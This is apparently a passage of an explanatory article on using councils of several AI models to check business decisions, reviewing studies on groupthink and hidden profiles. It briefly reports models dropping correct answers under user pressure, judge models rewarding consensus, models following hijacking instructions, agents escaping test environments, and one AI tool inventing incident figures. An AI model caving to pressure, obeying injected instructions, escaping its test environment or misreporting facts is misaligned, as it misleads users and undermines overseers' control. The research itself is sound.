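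A council ends with one model merging the answers. The best-known example is LLM Council, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote as a weekend project in late 2025. According to VentureBeat, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 first answer separately. Each model then reads the answers with the models' names removed and ranks them. Finally, a "chairman" model, Gemini 3, receives the question, the answers and the rankings, and writes a single reply. D's advice could be lost at either of the last two steps, if A, B and C rank it last or if the chairman reduces it to a sentence about risk.

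Karpathy noticed that the models often ranked another model's answer above their own. But they also consistently praised GPT-5.1, which he found too wordy. Although this is only one user's impression, it suggests that a council's rankings can reflect its members' shared tastes when those differ from the user's.

### What a merged answer leaves out

Krishnan (2026), in *LLM councils show groupthink*, measured how many good ideas are lost when several models' answers are merged. Three models answered eight strategy problems and eight writing tasks. Then either a fourth model blended the three answers, or a council merged them after a round of peer review. Two judges rated the ideas in the original answers without knowing which model had produced each idea or whether it had survived the merge.

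Blending kept 22% of the good ideas that only one model had raised, and the peer-review council kept 24%. One of the lost ideas, from a plan for recovering damaged data, was to ask customers to confirm any doubtful details when they next logged in. The council kept about a third of the good ideas that several models had raised, so peer review seems to favour ideas that are already popular.

By this measure, both kinds of merging did worse than choosing one of the three answers at random, which would keep a third of the single-model ideas on average. But the measure is rough. When a model picked one whole answer instead of merging, only 24% of the shared ideas appeared to survive, though a random pick should have kept at least two-thirds because each shared idea was in at least two of the three answers. Krishnan had few shared ideas to count, and the matching may have missed some that were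 present.

Listing the disagreements before writing the final answer seems to help. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), an analyst model first set out the claims, agreements and conflicts in three answers. The final answer kept 51.1% of the valuable points that only one model had made, compared with 43.7% for direct merging. The overall benefit is less clear, because the answers scored 1.87 points higher in the full comparison but 1.69 points lower on the 68 tasks for which the recorded model versions matched.

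### A decisive fact that only one agent has

Psychologists call a group decision a "hidden profile" when the facts everyone knows point to the wrong choice and the facts that would correct it are scattered among the members. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this kind. Groups of four AI agents discussed two options and then voted, in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property. The evidence they shared favoured the worse option, but individual agents held facts that should have been enough to show that the other option was better.

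Across 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly every time. If four agents voted by tossing coins, the better option would get at least three votes 31% of the time (5/16), so most of the groups did about as well as chance or worse.

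Anthropic tested only its own Claude models, although *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) says "most model families" got the low scores. Each group used a single model, so the experiment doesn't show how a group of models from four developers would do.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, set out the facts of a similar task, which shows how a run can go wrong. Four agents must decide where to send people in an emergency. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy and a mudslide across its walking trails. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

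- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

None of these facts rules out a destination by itself. The first two together mean the bridge will flood, and the last two mean the tunnel is blocked, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. In a typical failure, one agent proposes East Town because of its shelter and volunteers. Another replies, "I agree—let's choose East Town", and the group settles on it before anyone has connected the truck with the fire. In better runs, an agent says that a point about the dam is new to it and asks what else the others know.

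On this task and two like it, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 0.8% of the time before discussion and 23.3% after it, compared with 73.3% for agents that had all the facts from the start. Groups of people improved from 12.5% to 38.5%. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round, the agents' score after discussion rose to 96.7%. The agents could combine the facts once they had them, but had not brought them up in the original discussions. Only telling them to share everything raised the score to 46.7%. Adding an agent that summarised each round lowered it to 10%, presumably because the summaries repeated what the others had said.

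Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups averaged 30.1% accuracy, while single agents given all the facts averaged 80.7%. Anthropic found that more intelligent models did better in groups, but Li and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's performance in groups and its size or its accuracy when working alone. Li and colleagues tested older models, and only Mythos 5 stood out in Anthropic's test, so the improvement may be recent.

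The refrigerator firm avoids part of this problem by giving all its models the same documents. The problem returns if the models search the web separately and only D finds a new import duty. An embedded assumption can also stay hidden, just as a private fact can. D's three-year limit would reach the other models only if D stated it, and a discussion about sales forecasts might never prompt D to do so.

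### Right answers that models give up

A model may also state a right answer and then abandon it. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) examined how ten models responded when a simulated user challenged their answers to multiple-choice questions. If the model was right, the user expressed doubt, cited an authority or suggested a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 92.9% of questions correctly at first, but gave the right answer throughout all three kinds of challenge only 57.4% of the time.

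Changing an answer is often the correct response, so both kinds of change matter. Let F be how often a model drops a right answer after a wrong suggestion, and U how often it accepts a right suggestion after a wrong answer. Now take the questions on which two models disagree, and let r be the share on which the first model is right and s the share on which its partner is right. If the first model treats its partner's answer as it treated the user's suggestion, then:

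change in the first model's accuracy = s × U − r × F

The exchange helps when s/r is greater than F/U. The table gives both rates for six of the models.

| Model | Drops a right answer (F) | Accepts a right suggestion (U) | F/U |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.4% | 82.2% | 0.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% | 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.2% | 75.6% | 0.82 |
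| SmolLM3 3B | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Gemma3 4B | 49.9% | 35.8% | 1.39 |

Suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku and an equally accurate partner are each right on 40% of the questions they answer differently, and both are wrong on the rest. After reading the partner's answers, Haiku would be right on about 61% of these questions (0.4 + 0.4 × 0.998 − 0.4 × 0.476). Under the same assumptions, Gemma's accuracy would fall from 40% to about 34%. Most of the models in the table would gain accuracy from an equally accurate partner.

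The director would lose information, though. When only one of the two models was right, Haiku would adopt its partner's answer about three-quarters of the time, and a third of those switches would be to a wrong answer. The final answers would look unanimous whether Haiku had switched to a right answer or a wrong one. These models are old and the user gave no arguments, so newer models in a real debate may behave differently.

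Judge models may also respond to apparent consensus. *The Formalism Trap* (Shehata and Li, 2026) studied 22,500 answers by GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The answering models were given misleading material and a message about other models supposedly working on the same task. A judge model from a different family then scored how well each answer supported its claims, from 1 to 5. Answers labelled "social conformity" had about 43 times the odds of being wrong and still scoring 4 or 5 as answers without that label, with other labels held constant (e^3.75).

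That figure measures undeserved praise for an answer's reasoning, and doesn't show that judges changed their verdicts. It is also partly circular, because another AI model assigned the labels after reading the whole record, including the judge's comments and scores. One of those labels was "evaluator capture", the outcome the researchers were trying to predict.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* cites evidence that a judge's score shifts towards an earlier score it can see, even when it is told to ignore that score. A reviewer that reads another model's recommendation before forming its own could lean towards that recommendation in the same way.

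### More roles or a larger model

The same fact-checking study tested whether dividing the work among several roles improves the result. It used 300 real claims and gave every method the same evidence for each, with no web search. In the method with several roles, which the researchers call a Tribunal, two models first propose findings for and against the claim, with quotations. Software checks that the quotations are in the evidence. An auditor model then decides what each quotation establishes, without seeing what the proposer said it proved. Finally, software derives a verdict from the accepted findings or returns no verdict.

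| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One small model (9 billion parameters) | 186 |
| One larger model from the same family (27 billion) | 156 |
| Small model asked five times, majority vote | 196 |
| Tribunal alone | 153–164 |
| Small model, with the Tribunal's verdict replacing its own where there is one | 195 |

The larger model did worse because it declined to decide far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide. Used alone, the Tribunal returned no verdict on almost half of the claims. As a second stage, it improved every judge by 3 to 10 percentage points, although it overturned 4 to 5% of the verdicts that had been right. For the small model, however, it did no better than asking the same model five times, at a similar cost. All the models were fairly small open ones, so the result may not hold for the models a large firm would use. The firm still has a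 reason to compare any elaborate system with the cheaper option of asking the same model again.

### The case for discussion

The most favourable recent result comes from medicine. Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, adapted Karpathy's code to 100 written eye cases. They set up three councils, each made up of four models from different developers. The council of flagship commercial models, which included GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, made the correct diagnosis in 95.0% of cases, compared with an average of 90.8% for its members. Its answers were potentially harmful in 10.0% of cases, compared with 22.5% for its members. A council of open models made the correct diagnosis in 91.0% of cases, compared with 83.2% for its members, and its answers were potentially harmful in 22.0%, compared with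 38.5%.

The councils also produced more complete treatment plans, which suggests that the chair picked up steps that some members had left out. This is encouraging for a firm worried about omissions. But the study compared the councils with the average member, which is easier to beat than the best one, and a judge model did the grading. The study also didn't compare the councils with a vote on the members' separate first answers, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the models reading one another's work.

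Earlier studies reviewed in the fact-checking paper suggest that much of the benefit of debate may not come from models reading one another's answers. When researchers separated the effect of voting from that of discussion, a majority vote on the models' first answers accounted for most of the benefit. Comparisons at equal cost had mixed results. In one, a single call to a model did as well as or better than five multi-agent designs, while in another, debate scored 1.3 points higher than self-consistency, a difference within the margin of error.

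Mixing model families seems to make discussion more useful. In ReConcile, a round-table discussion among models from different families, the mix of models contributed the largest gain, while debate among copies of one model was not effective. A model that reads the reasoning can also recover a correct answer that a vote would discard. In *PoTRE* (2026), the merging step recovered 22% to 41% of correct minority answers.

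Discussion may help most after agents have shared all the facts. In the hidden-profile tasks, groups that disclosed everything and then discussed it scored 96.7%, compared with 73.3% for agents that had all the facts but no discussion. This comparison covers only three tasks.

### Keeping dissent in the exchange

Appointing a dissenter can stop a group from agreeing too early. When Li and colleagues told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to take an adversarial stance, the group's score rose from 23.3% to 49.2%. The score fell to 34.2% with two such agents and 24.2% with three, because the groups struggled to reach any conclusion.

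Using a different model for each point of view can also help. In *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026), seven evaluators each ranked three policy options from an assigned perspective, such as security or simplicity. They read a debate about the options but not one another's rankings. First choices clustered less on one option when seven different small models replaced a single shared model. The measure of clustering fell from 70.9% to 46.1% for a child welfare policy and from 46.0% to 22.9% for a housing policy. More variety did not guarantee that the evaluators represented their perspectives well, since both sides reasoned from their assigned values in only about half of the expected conflicts between values.

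An earlier version of Sela's system showed each model the others' criticisms. The models then switched to whichever option nobody had criticised, typically one that none of them had supported at first. In a business setting, that could produce a unanimous compromise with no real argument for it.

Other methods examine the disagreement more closely before settling it. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) uses the models' behaviour during a debate to decide when to overturn the majority. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) finds where the lines of reasoning diverge and examines the evidence there. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong and a minority right, this method found the right answer in 65% of cases, against 6.7% for an ordinary judge model. On competition problems the gap was much smaller, 82% against 73%. In the Vietnam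 example, the lines of reasoning diverge at the payback limit, so a method like this could lead the director to it.

Telling models to trust a lone dissenter would help with hidden profiles but do harm in tasks where a single source may be lying. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As that source lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

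When the director wants to know what each model assumed, the firm should record every answer before any model sees another's. A debate or council normally produces separate first answers anyway, so keeping them takes almost no extra work. A review needs one extra answer, which the reviewing model should write before it receives the draft. Recording separate answers matters most for questions of strategy or values, where nobody can check afterwards whether the models converged on the right answer.

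Sharing facts is different from sharing answers, because groups in the hidden-profile tests fail when members hold facts back. Once the firm has recorded the first answers, it can collect the facts behind them, give these to all four models and ask again. D might then drop its objection because the import duty has ended, in which case the director has learned something about Vietnam. But if D drops it only after reading that A, B and C are in favour, the board still has to decide on the three-year limit.

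## How to run the check and what it costs

The director in the Vietnam example needs only access to four models, a spreadsheet and a set of past questions with known answers to run this kind of check. Most of the cost is staff time spent finding out why the answers differ, so it makes sense to be selective about what to check.

### The procedure

A decision is worth checking when it is expensive to reverse and depends on judgement. A check that takes two days of staff time and costs about £1,000 pays for itself if it has a better than 1 in 400 chance of preventing a £400,000 mistake. A decision to spend £4 million on entering Vietnam easily passes that test, but the wording of a late-payment reminder to a shop does not. The current import duty doesn't need a panel either, because someone can look it up.

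The director then chooses models by comparing their errors on the firm's own past cases. Suppose the 200 past questions all had yes-or-no answers, and A got 30 wrong. B got 32 wrong, including 22 that A also missed. C got 40 wrong, including only 14 that A also missed. C is less accurate than B but a better partner for A, because it exposes 16 of A's 30 errors, while B exposes only eight. Pairing A with C also makes more work, with 42 disagreements to look into instead of 18.

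Such small counts are rough, and careless marking can distort them. Chen found that a program using the first answer letter in each response got one wordy model's accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points. Someone should read a sample of the marked answers before the firm relies on the scores.

The director gives each model the same neutral question and documents, in the same language and in a new conversation, and asks for a recommendation, the calculation behind it, the assumptions it depends on and what would reverse the recommendation. Putting the answers in a fixed form makes the assumptions easy to compare even when the recommendations match. If C had combined a three-year payback limit with an inflated profit forecast, the form would show both, even though C recommended entry, as A did. The director should not yet include one model's answer in another's prompt, because models' answers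 tend to shift away from minority views once the prompt contains the other answers.

The director then repeats the question ten times per model. That produces 40 answers, but for most of them someone only has to note the recommendation and the payback limit. Differences that persist across runs go through the tests for error, missing information and ambiguity described earlier, and whatever survives is probably an assumption. The director's record might look like this:

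| Difference | Cause | Who or what settles it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| B uses a higher import duty than the others | Out-of-date information | Vietnam's official tariff | B's figure is wrong |
| C gives profit before tax, the others after tax | Ambiguous question | Finance director | The firm rewords the question |
| D allows three years for payback, the others five | Convention | Board | The board chooses three years, when a bank loan falls due |
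| A moves assembly to Vietnam, D keeps it in Britain | Value priority | Board, after hearing from staff | The board keeps the British plant |

In this version of the story, the lone dissenter's limit suits the firm better than the majority's. The investment takes four years to pay for itself, so the board would have to reject it or find a cheaper way to make it.

If the firm decides before the answers arrive who will settle each kind of difference, nobody can choose the judge to suit the result. The record should include the date, the exact version of each model and the full answers. A year or two later, the firm can add what happened and see which differences mattered.

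### Five tools and one incident record

*Five AI Tools, One Atlas* (Miner, 2026) describes a small project that uses a similar method. Micah Miner, who writes about technology in education, is compiling a record of data breaches in schools and cases of AI systems escaping their test environments in 2026. Five AI tools (Antigravity, Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and a bot based on Grok) each build a separate collection without seeing the others'. A later step will sort the incidents into those that several tools found, those that only one found, and those on which the tools disagree. Miner keeps incidents that only one tool found because that tool may have read a filing that the others missed.

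When Miner published this account on 2 December 2026, the comparison had not yet taken place. Only Antigravity's collection had gone through a check, in which a separate AI session compared its claims with the original documents. Most of them were correct, but four details were wrong:

- The collection gave about 700 escaped agents out of 1,200 in an incident at OpenAI. Neither number appears in the companies' accounts.
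- It listed more than 17,000 "actions" by the attacker, where the source had counted recorded events.
- It credited runtime monitoring with cutting escapes by up to 96%. The figure actually came from telling the model the rules of its test environment.
- It dated an incident to January 2026, although the paper describing it appeared on 31 December 2025.

Reading the sources revealed these errors, so the case doesn't yet show that comparing tools would have revealed them. Another tool might have exposed the invented agent counts, but two tools could easily both confuse events with actions. The five tools may also run on fewer than five models, because a coding tool can use another company's model.

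Miner also found that original sources can conflict. Hugging Face said the attackers got in through a malicious dataset, while OpenAI later described exposed credentials and other weaknesses. Miner recorded both accounts with their dates. If the Vietnamese customs authority and a trade association published different duties, the director could likewise record both with their dates, then ask the authority which one applies.

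### What 1,000 claims cost to check

Suppose the firm's market research contains 1,000 factual claims, and A and B judge each one true or false. Each model gets 100 wrong, and their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3. By the false-agreement formula, both are wrong on 37 claims, so comparing their answers exposes the other 63 of A's errors. Only B is wrong on another 63 claims, so the two disagree on 126 in total. If a person needs 15 minutes to settle each disagreement, the review takes 31.5 hours, or half an hour for each of A's errors that it finds.

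Checking every claim would take 250 hours. Checking 126 randomly chosen claims would take 31.5 hours, the same as reviewing the disagreements, but would find only about 13 of A's errors, so the disagreements are a good guide to where to look. The 37 remaining errors are among the 874 claims on which the models agree. Checking 50 of those at random would take another 12.5 hours and find about two errors on average.

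The table shows how the figures change with a different second model.

| Second model's error rate | ρ | A's errors exposed, out of 100 | Disagreements | Review time | Time per error exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 75 | 101 | 25 hours | 20 minutes |
| 10% | 0.3 | 63 | 126 | 31.5 hours | 30 minutes |
| 20% | 0.3 | 44 | 188 | 47 hours | 64 minutes |
| 30% | 0.3 | 29 | 258 | 64 hours | 134 minutes |
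| 10% | 0.46 | 49 | 97 | 24 hours | 30 minutes |

A second model that is wrong 30% of the time doubles the reviewer's work and exposes fewer than half as many of A's errors. A weaker model is still worth using if its errors are unusual enough, as C's were in the earlier example, but the firm would have to measure how unusual they are.

The last row is closer to Chen's results for 15 leading and cheaper models, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.46 on a mix of tasks and 0.38 on a harder set. The review gets shorter as the correlation rises, but only because the check finds fewer errors. A drop in disagreements after a change of model doesn't necessarily mean that the answers have improved.

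These figures also assume that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer settles one disagreement in ten wrongly, about 50 errors remain instead of 37. With the same reviewer and a second model that is wrong 30% of the time, about 97 would remain, so 64 hours of work would reduce A's original 100 errors by only three.

### Fees, delay and confidential data

Model fees are usually a small part of the cost. Chen's core experiments with 15 models cost about $47, while 31.5 hours of a reviewer's time at £40 an hour comes to £1,260. Fees matter more to a company that checks millions of chatbot replies. Such a company could use cross-model perplexity instead. Gorbett and Jana estimate that methods that need a second written answer cost ten to a hundred times as much per question as cross-model perplexity.

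People cause more of the delay than the models do. The models can answer within minutes, but the board may not meet for a month. For decisions that can't wait, the firm could act on one model's answer and run the check afterwards, provided it can still reverse the decision.

Every additional supplier also receives the firm's confidential plans. If each has a 1% chance of leaking them, using four raises the risk to about 4%. To reveal less, the director can leave out the firm's name and multiply all the sums of money by the same number. An £8 million investment that earns £2 million a year still takes four years to pay for itself after this change, although advice that depends on the size of the investment might differ. The firm can also run a downloadable model on its own servers, so that no supplier sees the question.

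Developers update their models often, and an update can change how many errors a model makes and which ones it shares with the other models on the panel, so the firm has to repeat its test on past cases after each update. If four developers each release three updates a year, and someone has to mark 200 written answers after each update at three minutes per answer, re-testing takes 120 hours a year. Multiple-choice questions take much less time because software can mark them, but they are a poorer guide to shared errors. A firm that makes only a few large decisions a year would do better to test just before each decision.

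Responsibility can become unclear too. Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2026), in *Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY*, propose a panel of models for doctors and list unclear liability among the obstacles, along with the need for multiple licences and an uncertain return on investment. If four models and a reviewer all contributed to a bad decision, each supplier can blame the others. The refrigerator firm can at least settle responsibility internally by naming one person who answers for the decision, whatever the panel recommended.

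### When security rules limit the choice of models

The panel that does best on a firm's own tests may include a model the firm isn't free to use. In the United States, this problem mostly concerns Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Select Committee on China and the Homeland Security Committee released the findings of an investigation into American companies' use of these models (*Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

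In the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen write that a company that adopts a model also brings in its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices". This is also the case for cross-model checking, and it applies just as much to American models. The chairmen worry specifically that Chinese developers increasingly answer to their government and that their models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests may miss.

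The 12 recommendations reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These are proposals, not law. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, described the American approach in October as a mixture of procurement limits, technical defences and support for domestic models. If the proposals became law and the refrigerator maker sold to American military bases, it might have to drop Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM from that work, losing four model families at once.

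It is unclear how much variety the firm would lose. The chairmen cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and reproduce their abilities. If this distillation also passed on the American models' mistakes, a Chinese model would add less variety to a panel than its origin suggests.

The investigation also showed that people assembling a panel may not know which models are related. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer identified the base. Before then, a firm with both Composer 2 and Moonshot's own Kimi on its panel would have been paying for two models from one family without knowing it. The chairmen propose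 an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would help with this problem regardless of the merits of their other proposals.

There is a good case for using Chinese models where the law allows it. They are cheap. An article from the research organisation Brookings calls them "extraordinarily good" and criticises calls to restrict them that offer little or no evidence of a threat. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

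Running a downloaded model also solves two of the problems described above. Airbnb runs its versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. A downloaded model also stays the same until the firm replaces it, so the firm's measurements of the model's errors remain valid.

The risks depend on what the model does. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that, in CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from its task. DeepSeek's models also gave four times as many inaccurate or misleading answers on politically sensitive questions. Those models are now old. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to hijack than other Chinese models it had tested, though its safeguards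 against misuse were mixed.

A hijacked model can do serious damage if it sends emails or changes code, but on a panel it only answers a question. The worst likely result is a bad answer, which a person reads next to three others. Depending on a particular model is also less of a worry. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately in most other uses. A panel member is much more like those other uses, so it should be quick to replace.

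If the rules exclude Chinese models, the firm can test a European family such as Mistral's, or spend the money on an expert. Leaving out the Chinese models would probably matter most for questions like the one about compressors from Taiwan, although those are also the questions where a Chinese model's answer needs the most care.

### How people misread a panel

The usefulness of even a well-chosen panel depends on the person reading the answers. Most of the evidence for this comes from people who saw advice from one AI system, so it only indirectly shows how they would respond to several.

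When all the models agree, it can tempt people to stop thinking for themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The same wrong suggestion from four models might well be harder to resist, but the experiment didn't test that.

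People can also keep a correct judgement and still act on bad advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists on breast images with misleading AI estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, the trainees changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the wrong estimate. Similarly, a director might conclude that the sales forecast is too high but approve the expansion anyway because every model recommended it.

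Writing down a view before seeing the models' answers should help people keep a correct view when the models are wrong, but it can also lead them to keep a wrong one. In one part of *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people judged whether two faces matched and saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted them. They kept their correct answer 84% of the time when the advice was wrong, but they also kept their wrong answer 41% of the time when the advice was right. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw the advice in other ways.

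When the models disagree, there is the opposite temptation to pick the welcome answer. Suppose each model would endorse a bad plan 30% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of four endorses it is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴), so a chief executive who wants to enter Vietnam can usually find a model that agrees, even if the plan is bad. This is harder to do if the models' names are removed and someone with no stake in the plan sorts the differences. The board paper should also quote in full the strongest answer against the plan.

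Frequent false alarms cause a third kind of failure. When the second model is wrong 30% of the time, A is right in 89% of the disagreements, and a reviewer who keeps finding this will start to accept A's answers without checking. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, reports that clinicians dismissed alerts in some studies and relied too heavily on AI in others. The firm can track what share of its disagreements leads to a correction or a changed decision, and drop a model whose objections rarely do.

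*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice, although the mammogram experiment shows that experience does not guarantee protection. A finance director should therefore settle a dispute about payback, and someone who knows Vietnamese retail should settle one about shops.

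### Showing doctors the minority view

Abtahi and colleagues, at the Karolinska Institutet and other Swedish institutions, designed MEDLEY to make such misreadings less likely. Several models diagnose the same patient, and the system lists each diagnosis alongside the models that suggested it and what is known about their training. A diagnosis counts as primary if at least 30% of the models give it, as an alternative if 10% to 29% do, and as a minority view if fewer than 10% do.

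The screen proposed in Karolinska Institutet's *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026), an interview with Abtahi, at first shows only the consensus and an indication of its uncertainty, to avoid overwhelming doctors. Doctors have to open another view to see the other diagnoses. For routine cases with high agreement, the system may show a simplified result. The interview presents this as a way to keep doctors thinking for themselves.

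Nobody has tested whether it does. The researchers ran more than 30 language models on 12 invented cases, which showed that the software worked. They did not measure accuracy or safety, and no doctors used it on patients. Abtahi calls for studies comparing doctors who use MEDLEY with doctors who use one model or none.

One result suggests a weakness in hiding the minority view. In a case labelled Wilson's disease, an inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the body, 90% of the models gave post-traumatic stress disorder as the main diagnosis. The paper lists this as strong consensus and doesn't discuss the mismatch. The table may be mislabelled. But if Wilson's disease was the right answer, a doctor would have seen a confident psychiatric diagnosis and had little reason to look further. The design hides the minority view most thoroughly when agreement is high, which is also when a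 shared error is hardest to spot.

The trial also gave little support to choosing models by where they come from. In the case of familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease, European models mentioned the disease an average of 2.0 times each, compared with 5.6 times for American models. In the interview, Abtahi describes a single model trained on data from the eastern Mediterranean that caught a genetic condition all the others missed. That account closely resembles a hypothetical example in the paper. In the trial, 63% of the models identified familial Mediterranean fever.

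For a decision as large as entering Vietnam, the refrigerator firm can reverse MEDLEY's default and put D's objection on the first page. Unlike a busy doctor, a board that considers a few such decisions a year has time to read four answers.

### Alternatives to a panel

The cheapest alternative is to have one model argue against its own recommendation. The director asks A for the best case against entering Vietnam and which of its assumptions is most likely to be wrong. This may reveal more than asking A to list its assumptions, but A still has the same blind spots, and it will produce an argument whether or not a good one exists.

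A single model can also play several experts in turn. Abtahi and colleagues describe Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which does this for medical diagnosis. It reached up to 85.5% accuracy on simulated cases from a medical journal, compared with about 20% for general doctors. MEDLEY has no comparable accuracy figure. Giving a model different roles doesn't remove its blind spots, but a firm should try this option before paying for four suppliers.

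Outside data is better than either for questions of fact, such as the import duty. A panel becomes useful when there are too many claims to look up, because a reviewer can use it to pick out the ones most likely to be wrong.

Human experts cost more per hour than models, but they may know things that rarely appear in the text models learn from. A distributor in Hanoi may know that small shops get their refrigerators free from drinks companies, which would ruin the forecast even if all four models had accepted it. Experts also have their own habits and interests, and a distributor who hopes to sell the firm's products has a reason to be optimistic. The director should get the expert's opinion before sharing the panel's answers, for the same reason that the models answer separately.

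For the Vietnam decision, a sensible order would be to ask A to criticise its own advice, then look up the facts that matter, then run the panel, and then take the remaining questions to an expert. If the decision still depends on the sales forecast, a trial shipment of 50 refrigerators would probably be more useful than a fifth model, whose forecast could be too high for the same reasons as the other four.
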